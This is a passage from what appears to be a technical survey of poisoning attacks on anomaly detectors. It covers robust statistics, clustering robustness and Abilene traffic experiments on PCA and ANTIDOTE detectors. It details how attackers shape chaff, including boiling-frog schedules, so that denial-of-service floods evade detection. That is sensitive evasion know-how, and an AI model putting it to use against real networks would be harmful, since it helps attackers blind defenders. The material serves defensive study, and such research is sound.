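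These proofs assume that the attacker always knows the exact centre. The defender can safely use the resulting limits, because an attacker who knows less can't do better on average. Kloft and Laskov don't think the assumption is far-fetched, since someone who can observe traffic to the protected server sees roughly the data that the detector trains on.

The restriction to a single centre is more serious. The theorems extend to kernel methods, which let a single centre describe a region with a complicated shape, although an attacker may be unable to build the requests that the ideal attack requires. The theorems don't cover detectors with several centres, such as those based on k-means, where only the harmless items in a centre's own cluster pull it back. If a cluster normally receives 2% of the traffic, an attacker who supplies 5% of the total and aims it all at that cluster would outnumber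 the harmless items there by more than two to one.

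## Proofs about robust estimates and the destruction of clusters

The hypersphere detector protects its average by rejecting distant items. Another remedy is to replace the average with an estimate that a few extreme values can't move far. Statisticians developed such estimates mainly for faulty data, but many of their theorems hold whatever values the bad data take, so they also apply to poisoning.

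### Mean and median

An estimate's breakdown point is the smallest share of corrupted items that can make its error arbitrarily large, according to *Robust and Differentially Private Principal Component Analysis* (2025). For example, the readings 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12 have a mean and median of 10 and a standard deviation of 1.4. Their median absolute deviation (MAD), the median distance from the median, is 1. If an attacker replaces the 12 with 1,000, the mean jumps to 207.6 and the standard deviation to 396, but the median and the MAD don't change. One bad item can push the mean and standard deviation up without limit, however large the data set. To do the same to the median, the attacker has to corrupt three of the five readings. In large data sets the median's breakdown point approaches 50%, the highest possible, because beyond that the bad items outnumber the good ones.

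A breakdown point of 50% rules out unlimited harm but not smaller harm. Suppose the attacker replaces the 8 and the 9 with 1,000. The median rises to 12 and the MAD to 2. If a detector flags anything more than three MADs above the median, its cutoff rises from 13 to 18, and an attack that scores 17 now passes.

The attacker can also do useful damage with much less than 40% of the data. Suppose the scores follow a bell curve and the cutoff is three standard deviations above the centre, which is about 4.4 MADs. If the attacker adds very high scores until they make up 10% of the data, the median and the MAD both rise a little, and the cutoff moves to about 3.6 standard deviations, or 19% farther out. The exploits that Kloft and Laskov measured were only 6% to 18% of a radius outside their detector's boundary, so a limited shift can be enough.

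### PCA when some rows are arbitrary

Ordinary PCA is as fragile as the mean. In *Principal Component Analysis with Contaminated Data*, Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2010) note that a single corrupted item can spoil its output. The ANTIDOTE traffic detector ranks directions by the MAD, a robust measure, instead of the variance, but finding the best direction under such a measure becomes extremely hard when there are many dimensions. Discarding items with a large Mahalanobis distance can also fail in high dimensions. With thousands of dimensions, random noise alone puts every genuine item far from the centre, so corrupted items of modest size that all lie in one direction can look less unusual than the genuine ones.

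Xu and colleagues' algorithm runs PCA repeatedly. After each run it measures the variance along the chosen directions, leaving out the most extreme items. It keeps those directions if this variance is the highest so far. It then removes one item at random, favouring items that extend far along those directions. If corrupted items produced the directions, the algorithm will probably remove one of them. Corrupted items that don't extend far stay in the data, but they can't distort the result much.

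The theorem assumes that each genuine item is a signal with a few dimensions plus Gaussian noise in many. The signal has to be symmetric in all directions and rarely take extreme values. A share λ of the items may be anything. With the suggested settings and very large data sets, the directions capture at least this share of the signal's variance:

V(1 − λ(1 + κ)/((1 − λ)κ)) / (1 + κ) × V(1 − λ/(1 − λ)).

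Here V(a) is the share of the variance that comes from the central fraction a of the signal, and κ is the positive number that maximizes the bound. The breakdown point is 50%, but the guarantee weakens long before that. For a Gaussian signal, the guarantee is about 53% of the variance when 1% of the items are corrupt, and 8% when 10% are. These are worst-case figures, so the algorithm may do much better in practice.

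Later algorithms have a much smaller guaranteed error when few items are corrupt. Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues (2023), in *Nearly-Linear Time and Streaming Algorithms for Outlier-Robust PCA*, consider an attacker who inspects all the clean data and then replaces a share ε of the items with anything. The clean items must be independent draws from a distribution with a mean of zero and tails about as light as a bell curve's. Their algorithm finds a direction whose true variance is at least

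1 − O(ε log(1/ε))

times the largest possible. The O hides an unspecified constant. Leaving that constant out, the loss is about 5% for ε = 1% and 23% for ε = 10%. The theorem covers only small values of ε, but no algorithm could improve much on its error.

The method builds on a simpler one, which finds the direction of greatest variance and compares the ordinary variance along it with a robust estimate. If the two agree, the direction is good, because corrupted items can't hide much genuine variance. If they disagree, a few items must be causing the difference, so the algorithm filters them out and tries again. An attacker could slow this down by planting items that each affect a different direction. Diakonikolas and colleagues therefore test a random mixture of the leading directions, which is likely to expose items planted in any of them.

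Network traffic fits these assumptions badly, because successive measurements depend on each other and the distribution drifts. The theorem also requires at least Cd/ε² items, where d is the number of dimensions and C is another unspecified constant. For the 54 links of the Abilene network and ε = 5%, d/ε² is 21,600, more than ten times the 2,016 rows in a week's retraining window. Guarantees for data with heavier tails are weaker. *Tractable Gaussian Phase Retrieval with Heavy Tails and Adversarial Corruption* (2026) relies on one that requires only bounded fourth moments. That guarantee holds when an attacker corrupts at most 1/36 of the items, or 2.8%, and its error includes a term proportional to √ε, which shrinks slowly as ε falls.

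Another limitation is that Diakonikolas and colleagues guarantee how much variance the returned direction captures, but not that it is close to the leading direction. If the two leading directions have variances of 100 and 95, an algorithm that returns the second captures 95% of the most variance any one direction can, but that direction is at right angles to the first. An anomaly detector that uses it could treat the wrong kind of variation as normal.

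### Small changes to every row

An attacker can exploit directions of nearly equal variance without planting outliers. In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Subspace Learning*, Li, Lai and Cui (2019) derived the strongest attack on ordinary PCA for an attacker who sees the whole data table and can alter every entry. The attacker's budget η limits the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Within that budget, the attacker tries to turn the k-dimensional subspace that PCA finds as far as possible from the original one, measured by the largest angle between them.

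The answer depends on two singular values, which measure how far the data spread along each principal direction. The subspace keeps the kth direction, with singular value σₖ, and leaves out the next, with singular value σₖ₊₁. The cheapest way to make PCA swap them is to shrink one and stretch the other until they meet halfway. Each then changes by half the gap, so the budget required for a 90° turn is

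η = (σₖ − σₖ₊₁)/√2.

No attacker with a smaller budget can turn the subspace that far. Dividing the budget by the square root of the number of rows gives the typical change per row. If the standard deviations along the two directions are 10 and 9, a typical change of 0.71 per row is enough. An attacker who must apply the same pattern of change to every row, varying only its strength, needs √2 times the budget.

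Li and colleagues tested the formula on a model that used four principal components to predict the octane rating of gasoline, with data from 60 samples measured at 401 wavelengths. The model's accuracy dropped sharply at the predicted budget. For network traffic the formula is pessimistic, since real attackers can't reduce other people's traffic and rarely see the whole table. But the robust PCA theorems assume that most rows are untouched, so they wouldn't cover this attack or chaff that alters every row.

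A 90° turn may also be less harmful than it sounds, because only one of the k directions has to change, and the detector misses an attack only if the attack lies largely within the new subspace. *Mean-Shift PCA by Knockoff Mean* (2026) similarly finds that when contamination shifts the mean, the only harm is a change in the order of the leading components. Keeping one more component might bring back the displaced direction, but the contaminated direction would still be in the normal subspace.

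### One added item that merges two clusters

A single item can make clustering fail completely, even when the groups are obvious. Suppose k-means divides the points 0, 1, 2, 10, 11 and 12 into two clusters. The best division is {0, 1, 2} and {10, 11, 12}, with a total squared distance of 2 + 2 = 4 from the two centres. An attacker now adds a point x above 12.

If x joins the upper cluster, it drags the centre towards itself, and the total becomes 4 + 0.75(x − 11)². The alternative is to give x a cluster of its own and merge the other six points. Their mean is 6, so the total is 36 + 25 + 16 + 16 + 25 + 36 = 154. Merging is cheaper once

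154 < 4 + 0.75(x − 11)²,

which happens when x is greater than about 25.1. Moving x even farther away doesn't change the result.

Replacing squared distances with plain distances turns a mean into a median, but it helps much less in clustering. In this example, the resulting method, k-medians, merges the six points once x exceeds 37. *Robustness properties of k means and trimmed k means* (García-Escudero and Gordaliza, 1999) studies a family of such penalties and finds that those that protect a single centre don't protect several. Merging two clusters adds a fixed amount to the total penalty, while keeping a lone outlier in either of them adds an amount that keeps growing with the outlier's distance. *Robust k-means* analyses a different variant, borrowed from outlier detection in regression, and proves that two outliers can break it, though it can still recover the clusters in well-structured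 data.

Hennig (2008), in *Dissolution point and isolation robustness*, measures the damage to each cluster separately, because a breakdown point for the centres doesn't show which clusters survive. He compares an original cluster with the most similar group in the new clustering, ignoring the added items. Similarity is the number of items the two share divided by the number in at least one of them, and a cluster has dissolved if its best match scores one half or less. Its dissolution point is the smallest share of added items that can cause this. In the example, {0, 1, 2} contains three of the six merged points, as does the other cluster, so both score exactly one half and dissolve. If the original clusters had 90 and 10 items, the larger would survive the merger with a score of 0.9 and the smaller would dissolve with a score of 0.1. An attacker could thus make a small malware family disappear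 into a large one while most of the clustering looked unchanged.

Hennig's other criterion, isolation robustness, concerns whether a given number of added items can join clusters that are arbitrarily far apart. A single item can do this to k-means with a fixed k, because the attacker can always place it even farther away.

### Trimming

Trimmed k-means leaves a fixed share α of the items unclustered, without requiring the user to identify outliers in advance. García-Escudero, Gordaliza and colleagues describe the algorithm in *Robustness and Outliers*. It starts from random centres and works like ordinary k-means, except that each round uses only the n(1 − α) items closest to their nearest centres. The user runs it from several starting points and keeps the result with the lowest objective value. If it trims one of the seven points in the example, the added point cannot merge the two clusters.

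Trimming can also remove bridge points, because they are far from every centre. These points may have unremarkable values on every measurement, so ordinary outlier tests miss them. García-Escudero and colleagues give an example with artificial data in which trimming 10% of the items recovers three groups despite bridge points between them.

The attacker's best response is to place the added items close together. Suppose the genuine clusters have 1,000, 1,000 and 50 items, and an attacker adds 60 identical items far away. The operator asks for three clusters and trims 60 items, exactly the right number. But the 60 identical items form a cluster with no internal spread, so the clustering error is lower if they are kept and the genuine cluster of 50 is trimmed, along with ten outlying items from the larger clusters. The protection that trimming gives therefore depends on the size of the smallest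 cluster as well as on α.

*Simple KNN-Based Outlier Detection Achieves Robust Clustering* (2026) shows that a simple filter can avoid this problem when the data has z outliers and every cluster has at least 3z items. The filter removes the z items that are farthest from their 2z-th nearest neighbours. Bunching the outliers together doesn't defeat it, because each outlier can have at most z − 1 others near it, so its 2z nearest neighbours must include genuine items. Running ordinary k-means on the remaining data then gives an objective value within a constant factor of the best possible. The theorem would not protect the cluster of 50, since with 60 outliers it requires at least 180 items in every cluster.

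The operator also has to know z or choose α. *Regularized trimmed Factorial and Reduced K-means for contaminated high-dimensional data* (2026) notes that the trimming share changes both the groups and the items that represent them, and that recent work chooses it together with the number of clusters. Instead of trimming, Malik, Kargin and Hassibi (*Distributionally Robust K-Means Clustering*, 2026) choose centres that minimise the worst-case cost over all distributions within a set distance of the observed data. They report better resistance to noise and outliers on benchmark data. But the operator has to choose that distance, and an attacker may be able to push the data beyond it.

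### Why fixing the number of clusters matters

The outlier in the example makes the two original clusters merge because k-means is limited to two clusters. With k = 3, the outlier would get its own cluster and the original two would survive, but the attacker could then add another outlier elsewhere. Hennig (2004), in *Breakdown points for maximum likelihood estimators of location-scale mixtures*, proved a similar result for a related method that models each cluster as a bell curve. If the number of clusters is fixed, r added items can break r clusters, as long as r is smaller than that number. For a data set of n items, the breakdown point is r/(n + r), which is tiny when n is large. Using curves with heavier tails, or adding a component for background noise, doesn't raise it much.

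Estimating the number of clusters from the data does help, because extreme outliers then form clusters of their own without disrupting the others. A common method scores each possible number by how well the model fits, minus a penalty for every extra parameter. Hennig found some data sets so stable under this method that an attacker would have to add more items than the data set originally held to destroy a cluster. However, adding items inside the range of the data can still reduce the number of clusters the method selects.

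Hierarchical clustering with a distance cutoff doesn't fix the number of clusters either, so a distant item just forms its own cluster. Bridge points can still join clusters, which is why simulated attacks on malware clustering use them. Under single linkage, g bridge points can span a gap of at most g + 1 times the cutoff, so g items can't merge clusters that are farther apart than that.

### When separated clusters are safe

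*Consistency and inconsistency in k-means clustering* (2025) repeats the standard conclusion that k-means is not robust in any of the usual senses. That conclusion assumes the attacker can place items at any distance. If measurements have a limited range, large clusters are much harder to merge. The table shows how far out one added point must be to merge the two groups in the example, first with the original six points and then with 1,000 items at each of those six positions.

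| Method, when asked for two clusters | Six items | 6,000 items |
|---|---|---|
| Single linkage | 20 | 20 |
| Average linkage | 21 | 21 |
| Complete linkage | 22 | 22 |
| k-means | 25.1 | 398 |
| k-medians | 37 | 26,011 |
| Trimmed k-means, one item trimmed | never | never |

Ackerman, Ben-David and colleagues (2013), in *Clustering Oligarchies*, proved that this difference is general. They assume that no two items, genuine or added, are more than 1 apart. Linkage methods that stop at k clusters are still vulnerable to k − 1 added items, however large the genuine clusters are. The attacker places these items far from each other and from everything else, so each forms its own cluster and all the genuine data fall into the remaining one.

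For k-means, a step in their proof gives a condition under which no genuine item changes cluster. Let s be the width of the widest genuine cluster and m the number of items in the smallest. Suppose that items in different clusters are always more than α times as far apart as items in the same cluster, with α at least 3. (This α has nothing to do with the trimming share.) If the algorithm starts with one centre inside each genuine cluster, the clusters survive intact as long as the attacker adds no more than

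m(α − 1)s/2

items. With m = 1,000, s = 0.1 and α = 5, that allows 200 added items. Even if all 200 join the same cluster, they can move its centre by at most 200/1,000 = 0.2, which is too little to bring any genuine item closer to another centre.

An operator can't tell which starting points meet this condition. The usual practice is to run k-means many times from random starts and keep the cheapest result. Ackerman and colleagues prove that this works too, but the guarantee is weaker and requires a great many runs: about 81,000 for ten equal clusters and 95% confidence. It limits the share of pairs of genuine items that change from being together to being apart, or the reverse, to

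(8/α²)(1 + 4g/(ns²)) + 2kβ²,

where g is the number of added items, n the number of genuine ones, and β the share of genuine items in the largest cluster. With 20 equal clusters, the last term alone is 10%. Merging two of those clusters would change only 0.5% of pairs, so the theorem rules out mass mergers but not that one.

K-means can lose this protection if the starting centres are chosen differently. One common method picks items as far from each other as possible. Ackerman and colleagues show that this makes k-means vulnerable to k − 1 added items, like the linkage methods, because the attacker's outliers become starting centres.

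## Traffic experiments that poison PCA detectors

The PCA traffic detector is harder to analyse than an average or k-means, so the evidence about poisoning it comes mainly from experiments, most of which used traffic recorded on the Abilene network.

### The detector and its blind spots

In *Diagnosing Network-Wide Traffic Anomalies*, Lakhina, Crovella and Diot (2004) tried to detect sudden changes in origin-destination flows. Such a flow is all the traffic that enters a backbone network at one node and leaves it at another, unlike the single-connection flows that worm filters examine. Measuring every flow directly took a lot of resources, so they used the byte counts that operators already collect for each link. Each link carries many flows, so a spike that is obvious in one flow can be nearly invisible in the link's total. But the spike appears at the same time on every link along the flow's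 route, and PCA can reveal that pattern.

They fitted PCA to one week of traffic from Abilene and two weeks from Sprint's European backbone. To choose the normal subspace, they took components in order of variance and stopped before the first one along which the traffic strayed more than three standard deviations from its mean. This rule kept four components in each data set. The first components followed the daily rhythm shared by the links, while some of the later ones contained isolated spikes. The researchers calculated the alarm threshold from the variance in the discarded directions, assuming that normal traffic roughly follows a bell curve.

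In the first Sprint week, the detector caught all nine of the large anomalies that a separate analysis of the flows had found, with one false alarm in 999 other intervals. On Abilene it caught five of six, with ten false alarms. When Lakhina and colleagues injected large artificial spikes, it caught 93% of them on Sprint and 90% on Abilene.

They also worked out when the detector is certain to catch a surge. Let r be a list with a 1 for each link on the flow's route and a 0 for every other link. One extra unit of traffic on the flow then adds a residual of length

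ν = ‖(I − VVᵀ)r‖.

If T is the longest residual that doesn't set off the alarm, the detector always catches a surge larger than 2T/ν. The factor of 2 allows for ordinary variation that can cancel part of the surge. To hide a surge that large, an attacker has to raise T or lower ν.

Nelson calculated ν, which he calls the residual rate, for every Abilene flow in each of 24 weeks. The median was above 1 for about 99% of the flows, all except the two between Chicago and Los Angeles, so a surge on almost any flow would have produced a substantial residual. Lakhina and colleagues had already noted that the normal subspace tends to line up with the flows that vary most, which makes surges on those flows harder to detect. An attacker adds chaff to the chosen flow to make it one of these high-variance flows.

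### How extra variance hides an attack

Suppose a network has two flows, A and B, which vary independently and use separate links. A has a variance of 100 and B has a variance of 1. A detector that keeps one component keeps the direction of A, so the residual is B's departure from its average. If the alarm goes off at three standard deviations of the residual, the detector catches any surge on B larger than 3.

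An attacker who plans to flood B first adds chaff with a variance of 24 while the detector is collecting training data. B's variance rises to 25 and its standard deviation to 5, so the threshold rises from 3 to 15. A still varies more than B, so the component doesn't move, but a surge of 10 on B now passes.

Chaff with a variance of 120 raises B's variance to 121, which is more than A's, so the component turns towards B. The detector then treats all variation on B as normal, and an attack there leaves no residual, however large. In the earlier formula, the weaker chaff raised T, while the stronger chaff reduced ν to zero. Real flows share links and daily rhythms, so the subspace usually turns gradually instead of switching from one flow to another.

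Chaff can only add traffic, so it also raises the average. If the attacker adds either a fixed amount or nothing in each interval, with equal probability, chaff with a variance of 24 raises B's average by 4.9, and chaff with a variance of 120 raises it by 11. Rarer, larger bursts would add less traffic for the same variance, but at a greater risk of being noticed. Bursts in one interval out of ten produce a variance of 120 and raise the average by only 3.7, but each burst is 37 units high, and the clean detector flags anything above 3.

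### Three ways to choose the chaff

The attacker in these experiments wants to send a flood of traffic across the backbone to overwhelm a victim (a denial-of-service attack) without setting off the alarm. They control some customers' machines or a router at the node where the flood will enter. In the week before the attack, they send chaff from that node along the flow that the attack will use.

The uninformed attacker uses the coin-toss scheme. The locally informed attacker, who might learn the volume x on the entry link by intercepting the operator's own traffic reports, uses a scheme called "add more if bigger", which adds

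(max{0, x − α})^θ

in each interval. Here α is usually the average traffic and θ sets the strength. If θ is 2, an excess of 2 units attracts 4 units of chaff and an excess of 4 attracts 16, so most of the chaff goes into the peaks.

An attacker who knows when the link is busy can add chaff at the traffic peaks, which raises the variance more than adding the same amount independently of the traffic. If traffic has a standard deviation of 10 and independent chaff has one of 5, the variance of their sum is 10² + 5² = 125. If the chaff instead rises and falls exactly in step with the traffic, the variance is (10 + 5)² = 225.

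The globally informed attacker, who even knows future traffic, can add chaff anywhere. Nelson wrote this attacker's task as an optimisation problem. Let X be the table of clean training traffic, A the table of added chaff, and x the traffic on all links at the moment of the attack. The attacker chooses A to maximise the size d of the flood that can pass:

maximise d, subject to ‖(I − VVᵀ)(x + dr − μ)‖ ≤ T.

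The detector learns V, the mean μ and the threshold T from X + A, so all three depend on the attacker's choice of A. No entry in A may be negative, and the total chaff may not exceed a fixed budget.

This problem is hard to solve because V depends on A in a complicated way. Nelson replaced it with the easier problem of maximising ‖(X + A)r‖ within the same budget, after subtracting each link's average from X. Here (X + A)r lists the combined traffic on all the links of the target's route in each interval, and the attacker tries to maximise the sum of the squares of these numbers. A computer can find good solutions by repeatedly adjusting the chaff in the direction that increases this sum and then cutting it back to the budget.

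The solutions put chaff only on the target flow's own links. This wasn't obvious beforehand, since an attacker might have done better by inflating a huge flow that already dominated the components and shared a few links with the target. At least in the simplified problem, an attacker who can add chaff only to the target flow would gain nothing from access to other flows.

The simplification assumes that traffic varies equally in a few directions and not at all in the others, which Nelson acknowledges isn't true in practice. The results for the globally informed attacker therefore show what one well-designed attack achieved, and an attacker with the same knowledge might do better.

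### One week of poisoning

Nelson and his colleagues used Abilene traffic from March to September 2004. The network had 12 nodes and therefore 144 origin-destination flows, including those that enter and leave at the same node. The data cover 54 links, made up of the 15 connections between nodes, counted once in each direction, plus one entry link and one exit link at each node.

For the one-week attack, they trained the detector on one week in August and tested it on the next. They poisoned the flows one at a time, retraining the detector for each. They then simulated an attack on every flow in each of the 2,016 five-minute intervals, or about 290,000 attacks. Each attack replaced the flow's traffic with a fixed volume, 1.5 times the threshold Lakhina and colleagues had used to count a spike on Abilene as an anomaly.

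Without poisoning, the detector missed 3.67% of the attacks. When chaff increased average traffic on the affected links by 10%, the false negative rate rose to 28% for the locally informed attacker and 38% for the globally informed one. It rose least for the uninformed attacker. With about 30% extra traffic, the globally informed attacker got more than 90% of attacks through, although Nelson thought that much chaff would probably attract attention. Rubinstein and colleagues had reported similar results in 2008. In their experiments, 4% extra traffic doubled a false negative rate of 4%, and 10% extra raised it to 24%.

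Lowering the threshold wouldn't have solved the problem. Nelson calculated the detection and false positive rates at every possible threshold for the local scheme. With 10% extra traffic, the trade-off between the two was much worse than before, and with 20% the detector did little better than guessing. The attacker had stopped sending chaff by the test week, so harmless traffic was no more erratic than usual. Most of the damage must therefore have come from changes to the model of normal traffic rather than from an inflated threshold.

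Rubinstein and colleagues reported that keeping more components didn't help either. The two-flow example suggests why. Keeping a second component would bring A back into the normal subspace, but B would stay there too, leaving no residual to reveal an attack. In *Antidote*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) instead tried a detector built on a robust form of PCA.

The 10% figure is relative to the total traffic on the links, so the chaff is much larger relative to the target flow. If that flow normally supplies 5% of the total, adding chaff equal to 10% of the total triples it. Anyone monitoring the flow by itself would notice, but the PCA detector is used because monitoring every flow takes a lot of resources.

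Several choices in the test make it harder to predict how often the detector would fail on another network, though they matter less for comparing the detector before and after poisoning. Nelson picked the two weeks on which the unpoisoned detector missed the fewest attacks, so 3.67% is close to its best performance. Because every attack had the same final volume, an attack on a busy flow added less traffic than one on a quiet flow. The false positive rates are estimates because nobody had labelled the Abilene traffic. Nelson counted an interval as harmless if the flow was close to a smoothed forecast, which leaves out the unusual but legitimate traffic that is most likely to cause false alarms.

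### Poisoning over several weeks

The two-flow example also shows how quickly a boiling-frog attack can grow. Suppose the attacker uses coin-toss chaff of size c on B, and ignore B's own variation. Half the training rows are at 0 and half are at c, so the average and the standard deviation are both c/2. The new detector accepts anything up to three standard deviations above the average, which is

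c/2 + 3(c/2) = 2c.

The attacker could almost double the chaff the following week, but B's own variation would then push some rows over the threshold, so increasing the chaff by half each week is safer. At that rate, chaff that starts at 2 units reaches 23 in the seventh week, when its variance is about 130, enough to turn the component towards B. The attack can speed up because the accepted range grows along with the chaff. Sustained poisoning also moves the centre of a detector that averages a sliding window, but each item can move that centre only a fixed distance.

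Nelson tested this on the full PCA detector, retraining it each week without the flagged rows. After a first week of clean traffic, the attacker used the "add more if bigger" scheme and increased the chaff by a constant factor each week. Every week, Nelson measured how many denial-of-service attacks the detector would have missed.

| Weekly growth | Weeks of poisoning | Attacks missed | Total growth at that rate |
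|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10 | more than 50% | 22% |
| 5% | 3 | 50% | 16% |
| 15% | 3 | more than 70% | 52% |

Discarding flagged rows hardly slowed these attacks. At growth rates of 5% or less, the detector rejected only about 5% of the chaff each week. At 15%, it rejected much more at first, but the rejection rate fell to the same level after about a month because the detector had learned to treat the chaff as normal.

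A single week of poisoning needed about 18% extra traffic to reach a 50% false negative rate. Nelson contrasts this with the 5% schedule, and *Stealthy poisoning attacks on PCA-based anomaly detectors* (2009) concludes that boiling-frog attacks greatly reduce the volume of chaff. The size of the reduction depends on what the 5% refers to. Nelson first defines the schedule as multiplying the amount of chaff by a constant, but later describes the growth rate as the weekly increase in the links' average traffic. On the later description, three increases of 5% compound to about 16%, so the final week would need nearly as much chaff as the single-week attack, and the attacker would gain mainly by avoiding a sudden jump.

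The single-week attack used real Abilene traffic, but the multi-week attack used simulated traffic, because on the real data PCA often performed poorly from one week to the next even without poisoning. Nelson modelled each flow as a sum of regular cycles, with periods from 90 minutes to a week, and added random noise and occasional harmless spikes. He fitted the model to the Abilene flows but kept its underlying pattern the same every week.

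Nelson argues that steady traffic gives PCA its best chance, so an attack that works there would probably work in more realistic conditions too. That is plausible, because a slow increase in chaff is easier to hide when normal traffic is also changing. But drift could also hinder the attacker, because a detector with an outdated model flags more rows, and some of them would contain chaff. The experiment shows that discarding flagged rows doesn't stop a gradual attack on this detector, but the number of weeks in the table may not apply to a real network.

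### Failures without an attacker

The trouble on the real weeks raises the question of how well the detector worked before anyone poisoned it. Lakhina and colleagues thought operators would need to refit the model only occasionally, since earlier work had found the normal subspace for flows reasonably stable from week to week. Nelson saw instability over six months of Abilene traffic, though he didn't know whether it was typical or peculiar to that data set.

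Ringberg, Soule and colleagues (2007), in *Sensitivity of PCA for Traffic Anomaly Detection*, ran Lakhina's software on a week of traffic from Abilene and from Geant, a European research network. They measured how evenly traffic was spread over addresses and ports instead of its volume, and inspected the alarms by hand. When they grouped Geant traffic by the router where it entered, between 3.1% and 15.8% of alarms were false, depending on the number of components, which ranged from two to six. When they grouped it by incoming link, the share rose from 9.2% with six components to 31.6% with eight.

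Ringberg and colleagues found no reliable way to choose the number of components in advance. The three-standard-deviation rule gave two components for Geant's routers, where the proportion of false alarms was then about three times as high as with the best setting. For Abilene's routers, the rule gave zero components. Ringberg and colleagues suggest that the early results were so good because Lakhina's team knew both the method and the data very well, and that later studies reused the same settings and data.

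Brauckhoff, Salamatian and May (2009), in *Applying PCA for Traffic Anomaly Detection*, had even worse results on a link of SWITCH, a Swiss internet provider. To catch 90% of the known anomalies in one type of traffic, they had to accept a false positive rate of 49%. They blamed this mostly on PCA ignoring the similarity between traffic in one interval and the next. When they removed the daily and weekly patterns before running the detector, detection rose above 95% and the false positive rate fell to 22%. Their detector compared 28 measurements from a single link, whereas Lakhina's compared many links across a network, so the two sets of results aren't directly comparable.

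These studies make it harder to say how much an attacker gains in practice. Poisoning achieves little against a detector that already misses many attacks, or that raises so many false alarms that the operator ignores it. The increase from 3.67% to 28% applies to a well-tuned detector with traffic that suits it. The attack mechanism still holds, though, because PCA chooses its directions by variance, and anyone who can send traffic can add variance.

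An accident on Geant shows that this can happen on a real network. On 15 November 2005 the network had several severe outages, and at times only two of its 23 routers carried traffic. When Ringberg and colleagues fitted PCA to data that included the outages, the sudden drops added so much variance that they became part of the normal subspace. During the first outage, 75 of the 77 incoming links carried no traffic, yet the detector flagged less than 13% of the links.

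The outage was not designed to evade detection, and the model was trained on the same traffic it checked, so the experiment did not test whether poisoning in one week hides an attack in the next. Ringberg and colleagues also could not measure how many other anomalies the detector missed, because they had no independent list of them. They recommended removing large anomalies before fitting the model, but warned that medium-sized ones could pass through a coarse filter and still contaminate the normal subspace.

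## Traffic experiments with a robust PCA detector

Large anomalies distort PCA because variance squares each deviation from the mean, so a few extreme intervals can outweigh thousands of ordinary ones. Rubinstein and colleagues built ANTIDOTE, a detector that keeps such intervals in the training data but measures spread in a way they hardly affect. It uses robust estimates for the centre of the data, the normal subspace and the alarm threshold.

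### How ANTIDOTE works

The centre is the spatial median, the point with the smallest total distance to the training rows. Every row pulls on this point equally hard, whatever its distance, whereas a row's pull on the mean grows with distance.

ANTIDOTE then looks for the direction along which the rows have the largest median absolute deviation (MAD). Finding it exactly is impractical, so ANTIDOTE searches for a good approximation with PCA-GRID, an algorithm that Croux, Filzmoser and Oliveira published in 2007. The search starts with the direction of a single link and tries mixtures of it with each link in turn:

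w(φ) = cos(φ) w + sin(φ) e.

Here w is the best direction so far, e is the direction of the next link, and φ takes evenly spaced values from −90° to 90°. The mixture with the largest MAD becomes the new w. After going through all the links, the algorithm halves the range of angles and starts again, which refines w.

PCA-GRID then subtracts each row's component along that direction and searches the remainder for the next direction. It repeats this until it has as many directions as the operator wants for the normal subspace. ANTIDOTE scores new rows by their squared residual, as the plain PCA detector does.

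PCA-GRID needed a new threshold formula because Lakhina's, the Q-statistic, assumes a bell curve. Nelson found that the Q-statistic gave a reasonable threshold for plain PCA but set it far too low for PCA-GRID, so PCA-GRID would have flagged too much normal traffic. A likely reason is that plain PCA minimizes the sum of squared residuals, so its subspace leans towards the most extreme intervals and absorbs part of them. PCA-GRID leaves them in the residual, where they form a longer tail than a bell curve has.

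Nelson therefore fitted a Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails. He estimated its centre and width from the median and MAD of the squared residuals, so that a few poisoned rows can't inflate the threshold. For a target false positive rate β, the threshold is

median + (MAD/ln 2) × ln(1/(2β)).

For example, if the median is 4, the MAD is 1 and the target is 0.1%, the threshold is about 13.0. It would be 8.6 for a normal distribution with the same median and MAD.

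### Results with the original chaff

Nelson poisoned ANTIDOTE with the same chaff schemes and weeks of Abilene traffic that he used against plain PCA. At any given level of chaff, about half as many attacks evaded ANTIDOTE as evaded plain PCA. In one example with 35% poisoning by the globally informed attacker, plain PCA's first component turned sharply towards the target flow, while PCA-GRID's turned only slightly.

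A detector can miss fewer attacks by raising more alarms, so Nelson also compared ANTIDOTE and plain PCA at every possible threshold. He used the area under the curve that plots detections against false alarms, which is 1 for a perfect detector and 0.5 for guessing. On clean traffic, ANTIDOTE did slightly worse than plain PCA. With 5% extra traffic it did better, and its score stayed fairly stable as more chaff reduced plain PCA to guessing. These are averages, but ANTIDOTE also did better on most of the 144 individual flows with 10% extra traffic, and where plain PCA did better, both detectors scored close to 1.

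PCA-GRID also removed plain PCA's blind spot on the two flows between Chicago and Los Angeles, where surges left large residuals. Only the flow that enters and leaves the network at Washington was moderately vulnerable with both detectors.

In the multi-week attack on simulated traffic, with chaff growing by 1% or 2% a week, fewer than 20% of attacks got past ANTIDOTE after ten weeks. With 2% weekly growth, more than 50% got past plain PCA by then. At these slow rates, ANTIDOTE rejected about 9% of the chaff each week, compared with about 5% for plain PCA.

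When the chaff grew faster, at 5% and 15% a week, the share of missed attacks peaked within a few weeks and then fell. The chaff hardly rotated the subspace, so its residuals increased as it grew. ANTIDOTE then flagged and dropped more of the poisoned rows and trained the next model on cleaner data.

An attacker can choose when to strike, so the peak matters more than the later decline. But every row that ANTIDOTE rejects also sets off an alarm, and weeks of alarms could lead the operator to the source of the chaff.

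### Why random chaff still works

The coin-toss scheme was the weakest attack on plain PCA, but Nelson found that it was equally effective against ANTIDOTE. He explains that shifting about half the rows by a constant gives the data two peaks, and no subspace method can easily identify the original one.

In the earlier two-flow example, A has a standard deviation of 10 and B has one of 1. Bursts of 37 units on B in one interval out of ten were enough to turn plain PCA's first component towards B. But they raise B's MAD, multiplied by 1.48 to make it comparable to a standard deviation, only to about 1.1, so PCA-GRID's first component stays aligned with A.

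Now suppose the attacker adds c units to B in half the intervals. Ignoring B's own variation, half the values are 0, half are c, and the median is midway between them. Every value is then c/2 from the median, so the MAD is c/2, or 0.74c after scaling. PCA-GRID turns towards B once c exceeds 13.5, an increase of 6.7 in B's average traffic. Plain PCA is harder to fool in this example, because it turns only when c reaches about 20, an average increase of 10.

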